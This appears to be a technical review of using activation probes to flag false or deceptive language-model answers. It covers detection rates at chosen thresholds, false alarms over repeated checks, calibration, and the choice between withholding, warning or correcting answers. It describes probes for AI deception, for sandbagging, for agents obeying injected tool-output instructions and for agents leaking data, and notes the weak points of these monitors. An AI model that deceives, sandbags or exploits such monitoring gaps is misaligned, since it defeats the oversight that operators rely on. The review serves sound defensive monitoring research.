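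Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts of Gemini agents into a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 18.9% of the deceptive tasks at a false positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. Only 37 tasks in the test were deceptive, so the first two detection rates represent 7 and 21 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals of about 9% to 34% and 41% to 71%. The exact rates are uncertain, but a small change in the threshold clearly had a large effect on how many deceptive tasks the probe detected.

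*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Using a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output, Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would obey them. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%, which would still be very poor. This probe predicts obedience to an attacker rather than lying, but any probe can have a high AUROC and still detect few cases at the chosen threshold.

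An operator comparing probes should therefore ask for each probe's detection rate at the false positive rate the system can tolerate. That tolerable rate depends on the consequences of each false alarm, and Google's system for detecting misuse weights different kinds of error differently.

### Repeated checks

A system that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n checks on an honest task has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance that none of them raises one is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore:

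1 − (1 − p)^n

If a task has 50 steps, each checked independently with a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39.5%. Real checks are seldom independent, because the steps of a task share much of their context. Gao gives limits that hold whether or not the checks are independent. For n steps with a false positive rate of p each, the rate for the whole task is at least p and at most np, which here is between 1% and 50%.

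*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect. Its probe is meant to catch an agent at the moment it gives in to a recruitment attempt and leaks information. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of individual calls in control runs would raise an alarm. In tests with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of 38 leaking calls. In the 51 runs where the agent never leaked, it flagged only 5.5% of calls, but 30 of those runs had at least one false alarm. Setting the threshold on whole runs instead reduced that number to 2, but the probe then caught only 8 of the 38 leaking calls. Precision rose from 24% to 62%, although the 62% is based on 13 alarms.

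The figures from Zhang and colleagues need a similar adjustment. They report false positive rates per turn but detection rates per task, and tasks averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per turn would flag 15% of honest tasks. The true share is probably lower, because the AUROC, which compares whole tasks, would be hard to explain if the probe flagged that many honest ones.

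*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to control the false positive rate for a whole task. The method takes the highest score from each run in a sample of successful runs and sets the threshold from these maxima. A successful run triggers a false alarm only if its highest score reaches the threshold, so this rate applies to the whole run, however many steps it has, provided that new runs resemble those in the sample.

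They also replace the raw score with one that accumulates evidence. At each step, they compare how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one:

ratio = P(scores so far, if the run fails) / P(scores so far, if the run succeeds)

Several mildly suspicious steps can then together raise an alarm that none would raise alone. The researchers estimated these ratios with logistic regression from a few hundred runs. Across six datasets and three agents, the method detected failing runs better than a threshold on the raw scores did. The scores came from models that grade an agent's work, not from probes, but the method works with any score.

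Long answers raise the same problem. A probe that can stop an answer mid-sentence checks at every token, so the operator has to set its threshold using the highest score in each honest answer.

### Transfer to new data

A threshold that works on one kind of text can raise too many false alarms on another, where honest answers receive higher scores. Gao found this within a single benchmark, where two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Setting a new threshold can correct this kind of shift.

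Changing the threshold doesn't help if the probe ranks the answers badly. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of Apollo Research's three deception datasets had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on unseen examples from the same dataset. On the other two datasets the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so they mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would have raised this range to between 0.727 and 0.843, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that a reversal was needed.

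This doesn't refute the original result for Llama-3.3-70B, because the five models are much smaller and only read text that the larger model had written. Format may also explain part of the failure, since the role-play data is free dialogue and the underperformance data is multiple-choice answers.

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such failures in the training data. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, using factual statements preceded by instructions to be honest or to deceive, and varied the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%.

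The standard instructions gave an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies from the MASK benchmark. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. The researchers conclude that organisations should build specialised probes for the kinds of deception that concern them most. The reported gain is somewhat optimistic because they tried every instruction pair on each test set and reported the best result. Probes trained directly on examples from the test scenarios reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the activations did contain usable information.

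Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied instructions on 31 models and found no general gain. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the standard version. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. An operator therefore has to test a probe on the model it will monitor, with examples of the behaviour it should catch.

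### A calibration procedure

The operator should begin with honest answers from its own traffic, produced with the deployed system prompt and tools. Public chat data is a poor substitute if users ask about medicine or law. Each item in the sample should be the unit the system acts on, such as a whole answer or a whole task. The operator should combine token scores exactly as the live system does.

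When lies are very rare, unlabelled traffic is almost good enough for setting the threshold. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, lies can make up at most about a tenth of the top 1% of scores. Factual errors may affect a fifth of answers, so the operator has to check the sample against sources and remove the wrong answers. Otherwise the wrong answers will fill the top of the ranking and push the threshold too high.

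Measuring detection also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, and those labels can be unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues had a model review a public dataset on lying under pressure, the model disagreed with the labels on 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose that the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m honest answers. If the true false positive rate at that threshold were above α, all m answers would have had to avoid the top α of scores, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the operator needs:

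m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), capping the false positive rate at 5% requires 59 independent honest answers, and capping it at 1% requires 299. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) also calculates 299 for factory inspection. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few for even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

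These are minimum sample sizes, and a threshold set at the highest honest score may catch very little. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 1,000 honest answers, the operator can set the threshold so that four of them exceed it and still be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%. If ten exceeded it, the false-alarm rate in the sample would be 1%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

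Rare lies require much larger samples. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie and the probe still detected 73.2% of lies, 50% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.07%. Confirming that rate takes roughly 4,100 honest answers.

An acceptable overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for some users. Suppose that 95% of answers are in English, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, and the other 5% are in a language where the rate is 5%. The overall rate is about 1%, but users of that language receive more than six times as many false alarms per answer as English users. The operator should therefore measure the rate separately for each major language and topic. Each group needs its own sample, and with many groups, some will pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 groups at once, for example, the operator can divide δ by 20, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% limit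 from 299 to 597 answers per group.

Once the probe is running, people can check a random sample of its alarms to estimate precision directly, without knowing the base rate. If 14 of 200 alarms are correct, the estimated precision is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 11%. The operator should report such intervals alongside the detection and false positive rates, and state how many cases each one is based on.

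A model update changes the activations, so the probe's weights and threshold may no longer work as they did before. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes and classifiers for every model, including each model organism. After an update, the operator should at least rerun the honest sample and the labelled examples of bad behaviour. If only the honest scores have shifted, a new threshold is enough, but if detection has fallen at the same false positive rate, the probe needs retraining. A new system prompt, a new tool or a change in what users ask can also shift the scores. Until the new sample is large enough to set a threshold, the system can log the scores without acting on them.

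## Withholding the answer or warning the user

Once the probe's score crosses the threshold, the system can withhold the answer or show it with a warning that it may be wrong. Withholding keeps false answers from the user, but also correct ones that the probe flags by mistake. A warning lets the user see those correct answers, but relies on the user to heed it.

### Stopping an answer

Obeso and colleagues tested a version that stops the model as soon as any token's score passes the threshold and replaces the answer with a statement such as "I don't know".

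If the system streams its text, part of the answer is already on the screen when the probe flags an error. Suppose the model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2005. The error is in the last digit, so the probe's score may rise only after the user has read the rest. The system can avoid this by holding back the most recent tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds, while holding back a whole 500-token answer delays it by ten. The short buffer is enough for a flagged name or date. The longer wait is easier to justify for medical or legal advice, where a late alarm can undermine everything before it.

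The system should also delete the abandoned text from the conversation history, because the model would otherwise read it as context for its next reply. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes how an unsupported claim can become the premise of later steps.

A probe that scores names and dates separately lets the system cut one invented citation and keep the rest of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing incorrect statements raised users' trust. Cutting works for a reading list, where each item stands alone, but not when later sentences depend on the deleted one. It also fails when the answer falsely links two real people, because there is no invented name to remove. In both cases the system should withhold the whole passage.

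With an agent, the system has to read the score after the model writes a command and before the software runs it. Yu and colleagues would base the response on harm and reversibility, and would require extra checks on evidence and authority before any action that changes stored data or the outside world. Stopping only irreversible actions also reduces false alarms. In the earlier example of a 50-step task with a 1% false positive rate per check, allowing stops at only two steps lowers the chance of a needless stop from 39.5% to 2%. The system can still log the scores of the other steps, which is useful because a payment may be based on a false report written ten steps earlier.

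### What selective answering gains and loses

Obeso and colleagues measured the effect of withholding on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used probes with small trained additions to the model, which detect more than linear probes but can change what the model writes. To limit that change, they trained the additions on a combined loss:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · KL divergence

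The KL divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. The researchers set λ to 0.5. The probe loss at first covers every token, with extra weight on those inside labelled names and dates. It then shifts towards the highest-scoring token in each name or date, because the error is often in a single token. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model rated the altered model's answers better than the original's in 52.8% of comparisons with this penalty and 35.9% without it. The AUROC hardly differed (0.890 against 0.894).

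Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. Per 1,000 questions, that comes to:

| | No probe | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Lower thresholds further raised accuracy on the questions the model still attempted, but it attempted fewer of them. In the four other models, the same threshold removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers and 46% to 71% of the correct ones. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use where people expect helpful answers.

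A system can lower the error rate among the answers it gives by declining to answer nearly every question, so its accuracy on attempted questions has to be reported with the share it attempted. Yu and colleagues call this error rate "selective risk" and the share attempted "coverage".

Llama's seemingly tolerable ratio, about four wrong answers stopped for each correct one lost, comes from questions the model mostly got wrong. If the system stopped the same share of wrong answers and lost the same share of correct ones where 90% of answers were correct, it would stop 83 wrong answers per 1,000 and lose about 490 correct ones, or six for each error stopped. The real loss would probably be smaller, because models tend to encode easy facts more firmly. Even so, an operator can't assume that a ratio measured on hard questions will hold on ordinary traffic.

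### Telling the model to abstain

A simpler way to get fewer false answers is to instruct the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with an external gate, and with the two together. The gate doesn't read activations. It combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

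A is the share of three sampled replies that agree, P is the overlap between replies to the original question and a rephrased version, and C is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate withholds the answer when S exceeds 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote 50 test items, ten of them answerable. The other 40 had missing evidence, contradictory sources, on-topic text that lacked the answer, or a demand for a confident reply. The table shows how often each model gave an unsupported or wrong answer across all 50.

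| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Most of the combined system's effect came from the instruction. The instruction also made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each abstain on one of the ten answerable items, and so did the combined system. With so few items, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The gate alone withheld none of the answerable items, but it let through 70% of the unsupported answers to contradictory sources in both models. In these cases, the model picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. For example, with A at 0.67, P at 0.46 and C at 0.26, S is 0.54, just under the threshold. A probe might catch some of these confident errors, but Hintsanen did not test one.

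The gate was more useful when a model did not follow the instruction. On 100 questions with no supplied text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times when told to, and adding the gate raised this to 100. But the test counted every abstention as correct, even if the model could have answered correctly. With no text, C is 0, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. A gate this strict would also block many true answers.

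### How people respond to a refusal

In an experiment by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 participants 18 questions with correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, two or four refusals.

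Explaining refusals helped when they were rare. When the system refused two of 18 questions, a short explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Refusing also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. The participants had no stake in the questions, so their ratings are a better measure of annoyance than of the value of avoiding an error.

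The explanations in that study were that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. A system that withholds an answer because of a probe can't truthfully give either reason. It can instead tell the user that an automatic check found the answer unreliable, and suggest a source or a narrower question.

Users with real work to do are more accepting of withheld answers. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports on interviews with users of an AI assistant for policy and development research. Most welcomed an explicit "I don't know" in high-stakes work, although one participant threatened to go back to Google if it happened too often.

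Refusals can also change how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other was told that the AI would advise only when useful, and saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated themselves as financially expert accepted it 53.3% of the time after refusals and 38.2% without them. Everyone else accepted it 68.1% of the time after refusals and 73.4% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The advice was always sound, so the experiment measured how people react to refusals but not the benefit of withholding bad advice.

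### When withholding is worthwhile

The case for withholding is that people act on false answers, including ones they might have doubted. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases. No answer is better than a false one when the mistake would be serious or hard to undo and the reader can't easily check the answer, as with a drug dose. The case also depends on the probe's alarms being mostly right on that kind of question.

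The case against withholding an answer is strongest where most answers are correct and the user can check them quickly. A programmer who can run a line of code loses little by seeing a doubtful suggestion. Withholding can do harm when the user needs help urgently and can't get it elsewhere.

Withholding answers may also affect some users more than others. People asking about a rare disease or a small town will probably get more refusals, because the model knows less about these subjects, and they may have fewer other sources to consult. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked about equally well on different kinds of item, such as people and dates, but that result doesn't show whether users in one field or language lose more correct answers. Before withholding anything automatically, an operator should count lost correct answers by topic, and show a warning instead where the loss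 is high.

### What a warning can truthfully say

When a truthfulness probe raises an alarm, the system can fairly tell the user "This answer may be wrong." Saying "The model may be lying" is a much stronger claim. A false answer does not establish deception, as Yu and colleagues also stress, even if the model persists in it or contradicts itself. If only 7% of a deception probe's alarms are right, about 13 of every 14 such warnings would be false accusations. A more accurate notice is "An automatic check flagged this answer. Please confirm it before you rely on it."

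Readers interpret a percentage in different ways, even though it seems more exact. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

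A raw probe score is a poor figure to show users, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of error. If the operator has checked a sample of past alarms, the warning can include the error rate found: "About six in ten answers flagged like this contained an error." It should also explain that answers without a warning may still be wrong, since users could take the absence of a warning as approval.

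### Whether warnings change behaviour

Warnings have small effects on what people believe. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, on plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers carried a high or low confidence label, assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.62 out of 5 when the label was low and 3.77 when it was high. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so readers were poor at spotting errors on their own. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust dropped further if the label had shown high confidence. A probe that misses an error may therefore do more damage if the system labels unflagged answers as reliable.

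Marking the doubtful passage should help readers find what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people answering eight hard medical questions, for which the AI was wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw scores for each step of the argument, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

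The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, plausibly because readers trusted the unshaded words more. There was no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. With step-by-step scores, people opened a source link on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%. The whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI. None of the formats improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%.

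These scores came from the model's word probabilities and its own estimates, which are often overconfident. Marks based on a good probe might do better, which is worth testing directly. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

General warning banners have even less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to make amends. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable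 effect.

Flattery may be harder to discount than a factual error, so this result may not hold for false answers. A more specific disclosure can work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when told that a chatbot intended to persuade them, and 79.1% of those shown the notice remembered it afterwards. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. It adds that extra friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

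### Ignored alerts

A warning leaves the checking to the user, and many users don't check. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American users, 94.7% said they check some but not all of the time, which could mean rarely.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. For someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets mostly correct answers, a 10% false positive rate means about two mistaken warnings a day, and a 1% rate means one every five days. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that most quantitative studies of security and privacy notices find that people dismiss them more often than their designers would like. Some of those studies attribute this to habituation, in which people respond less to a notice the more often they see it.

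Professionals also disregard warnings. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts and similar notices, according to research cited in *Project Hermes* (2026). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. When so few alerts are real, overriding one is often right, but the habit can carry over to the alerts that matter. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because evaluating them was too demanding.

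An operator can use its logs to check whether users are ignoring warnings, by tracking how often they open a source or ask a follow-up question after seeing one. If that rate falls over the first few weeks while the share of correct alarms stays the same, users are probably ignoring more of the warnings. The operator could then raise the threshold for showing a warning and only log the weaker alarms, which would make each remaining warning more worth reading.

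## Regenerating or correcting the answer

The system can try to produce a correct answer instead of withholding the flagged one or adding a warning. It can ask the model to recheck its work, have it redo the suspect step, or sample several answers and use the probe to select one. It can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it writes. Any of these methods can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so an operator has to count these new errors as well as the corrections.

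### Rechecking, redoing and choosing

Goel and colleagues compared rechecking, redoing and choosing in one experiment. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and turned them into 1,400 partly worked solutions, or traces. 500 traces were clean and 900 contained a planted error. The error was a wrong operation (such as adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them), a result off by one, a wrong unit, a result ten times too large, or a percentage taken from the wrong base. Any later steps already in the trace followed from the wrong value.

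The researchers tested five model configurations: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. In all five, a linear probe separated corrupted traces from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. They then tested whether the probe could pick out, among the corrupted traces, those where the error had turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, so the probe could not identify which final answers needed replacing.

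When the probe raised an alarm, the system responded in one of three ways, up to three times per trace. It added a fixed instruction to recheck, or it deleted the previous step and had the model redo it. Or it sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score. On 65 traces with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers rescued | Correct answers broken |
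|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four and let the probe choose | 4 | 1 |

The recheck instruction changed nothing, although the paper's abstract groups it with the methods that break correct traces. It may have failed because the information that the probe found in the activations had little effect on what the models wrote about their own work. Each of the four configurations without extended reasoning produced 258 traces and expressed doubt in none of them. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and the error rate was about the same for both.

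Redoing a step changed many answers, but chance could easily produce a split of 21 to 16. The effect also varied with the kind of error. Redoing the step rescued seven traces with a wrong unit and broke one, while for wrong percentages it rescued two and broke four. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response by error type, but they don't have the classifier this would need, and each type had only 9 to 16 examples.

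Sampling and choosing rescued fewer answers than redoing the step did, but it broke only one answer. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four answers and broke none. This is weak evidence, because four changes that were each equally likely to help or harm would all help one time in 16. The procedure also took about ten times as much compute as running the model normally.

Even a perfect repair could not have corrected most of these answers, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Redoing the steps reduced the share of corrupted traces that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. An operator who judged the repair by the probe's score would have thought it very successful. As Yu and colleagues point out, accepting a local edit does not show that the final outcome has recovered, so any test of a repair has to check the final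 answer.

### Correcting one claim at a time

Asking a model to recheck its answer may work better when the request specifies the doubtful claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tested this on long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B. One probe locates each factual claim, and another estimates the probability that the model invented it. When that estimate exceeds 0.7, the system opens a separate conversation and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The system then inserts the result into the answer, and the model continues writing.

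With no extra training, this reduced invented claims by roughly 30%. When the researchers also trained the model using probe scores as rewards and had the probes choose the best of 32 proposed corrections, the reduction was 58%. Of those 58 points, 35 came from the effect of the inserted corrections on later text, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model inventing less in the first place. Some of the effect on later text may be caution, since answers with inserted corrections averaged about 59 claims, compared with 64 from the original model.

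Most individual errors still went uncorrected. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's invented claims. Of the claims caught, the system replaced 22% with a correct claim, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Overall, it fixed about 12% of the invented claims and retracted another 20%. About one flagged claim in seven was already correct, so the model could make it wrong by trying to fix it. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of the answer degenerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded the results and labelled the probes' training data, so the probes may share some of its mistakes, although the researchers audited its labels by hand.

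These results favour retraction over correction as the default, because correcting a claim requires a fact that the model may not have.

### Choosing among samples

If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, a probe might be able to identify the correct answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by sampling 30 answers to each question and having a probe choose the one it scored as most likely to be correct. The probe read the activations at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

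On trivia, mathematics and a test of gender bias in pronouns, the probe's choices were more accurate overall than the model's usual answers. The gain was small on questions the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model was mostly wrong or divided between two answers. Choosing among samples cannot help when none of them contains the right answer, which was the case for some questions the model consistently got wrong. Orgad and colleagues presented the procedure as a way to diagnose what a model encodes, not as a method for reducing errors.

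Later results are less encouraging. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions and tested it on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Both were far less accurate than a perfect selector.

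The probe mostly distinguished questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. That produces a high AUROC when the test pools answers to many questions, but it doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, so the probe would score a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. An operator who wants to use a probe to choose among samples should ask for this within-question AUROC.

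Where the probe reads activations may partly explain the difference from the 2024 result. Xi and colleagues read them just before the model states its final answer, while Orgad and colleagues read them at the answer. Unlike the newer models, the earlier ones did not write out long reasoning before answering. Researchers still disagree about how much usable knowledge a model has but does not express. According to Xi and colleagues, *Inside-Out* (2025) argues that models encode more facts than they express, while a study by Servedio and colleagues found that internal states only weakly identify the correct answer among a model's own samples.

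A probe can also beat random choice for trivial reasons. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions and was right 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, was right 35 times. Most sets of four included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to choose correctly. On another 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, too small a difference to show that the probe was better.

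Prasad and colleagues report a clearer advantage. With 256 proposed corrections per invented claim, choosing by probe was nearly 15 percentage points more successful than choosing by the model's own grades from 1 to 10. However, they had trained these probes specifically to recognize good corrections and good retractions, and self-grading may be easier to beat than a majority vote. Before adopting a probe-based selector, an operator should compare it with a majority vote and a few surface rules on the same samples.

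### Steering the model

Steering changes the activations directly, so it needs no second attempt. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made the best-known early case for it. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They trained a probe on each head of the model LLaMA-7B, selected the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted the output of each of these heads at every new token:

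h' = h + α · σ · θ

Here h is the head's output, θ is a direction associated with true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift.

On TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, the method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Vicuna, a related model, gave truthful answers to 88.6% of questions, up from 55.6%, but its share of informative answers, inferred from the scores, fell from about 93% to 84%. Some of the gain in truthfulness probably came from declining to answer more often.

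The direction the probe used to detect false answers was not the best one for reducing them. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the probe's own weights raised the score by about 4 points, compared with about 12 for steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

*Detection Without Correction* describes a much less successful test. The researchers asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and found a direction in their activations that separated right answers from wrong ones. They added this direction to the activations just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths, three positive and three negative. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

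This test was narrow. The researchers steered at one position and one layer at a time, whereas Li and colleagues shifted 48 heads at every token. Six of the seven models had no instruction training, and the weakest answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned. The score of exactly zero is surprising, because changing many answers should make a few of them right by luck. The steering may have had little effect on what the models wrote. The result is a good reason not to rely on this simple form of steering, but it doesn't show that stronger forms fail in larger models.

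*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric account of the gap between detection and control. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. They then found an angle of about 83°, close to a right angle, between a direction that detects invented names and the direction that makes the model decline to answer. The angle would be near 0° if detection and control were the same thing.

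Adding a detection direction computed from average activations made the model fabricate more. Adding a direction built from the words that typically open cautious and confident answers reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Rotating that direction by 15° towards the direction for declining to answer did better on new questions. The model then declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible-sounding ones, and wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real things. Because success meant declining to answer, this kind of steering is closer to withholding an answer than to correcting it. Operators can't use the angle to predict whether steering will work, because the researchers found similar angles whether or not they could steer the behaviour.

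Steering along the probe's own weights has another drawback: it lowers the alarm score whether or not the answer improves. Adding a multiple c of the weights w to the activations h changes the probe's total by a fixed amount:

w · (h + c·w) = w · h + c · (w · w)

If the total was 2, for a score of 0.88, and c · (w · w) is −4, the new total is −2 and the score falls to 0.12. A system that steers can then no longer use the same probe at the same layer to tell whether the answer is sound. It needs another check, such as comparing the answer with a source.

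### Sampling until the probe is silent

The simplest way to regenerate is to discard each flagged answer and sample again until the probe does not flag the result. The user then never sees a flagged answer, but many of the unflagged answers may be false.

Let q be the share of fresh answers to one question that are false, and let t and f again be the probe's detection rate and false positive rate. A share q(1 − t) of all samples are false and pass, and a share (1 − q)(1 − f) are correct and pass. The false share among the answers that pass is therefore:

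q(1 − t) / (q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − f))

At the earlier detection rate of 73.2% and false positive rate of 1%, if half of the fresh answers are false, 21% of those that pass the probe will be false. If 95% are false, 84% of those that pass will be. Passing the probe divides the odds that an answer is false by about 3.7, which is a modest improvement when the odds start at 19 to 1.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a checker that accepts every correct answer. The share of accepted answers that are false doesn't depend on the number of samples, but the chance of accepting at least one false answer rises with each sample. When 95% of fresh answers are false, that chance is 25% for one sample and 77% for five.

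Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a limited number of attempts. Let a be the share of samples that are both correct and accepted, and s the share that are accepted. The chance of delivering a correct answer within N attempts is:

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but the result can never exceed a/s, which is 16% for the question with 95% false answers.

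A system usually faces a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 questions are easy, with 5% of fresh answers false, and 100 are hard, with 95% false. With the same probe, the user receives:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers | False answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 860 | 140 | 0 |
| 1 | 851 | 38 | 111 |
| 2 | 894 | 56 | 50 |
| 3 | 898 | 68 | 34 |
| Unlimited | 904 | 96 | 0 |

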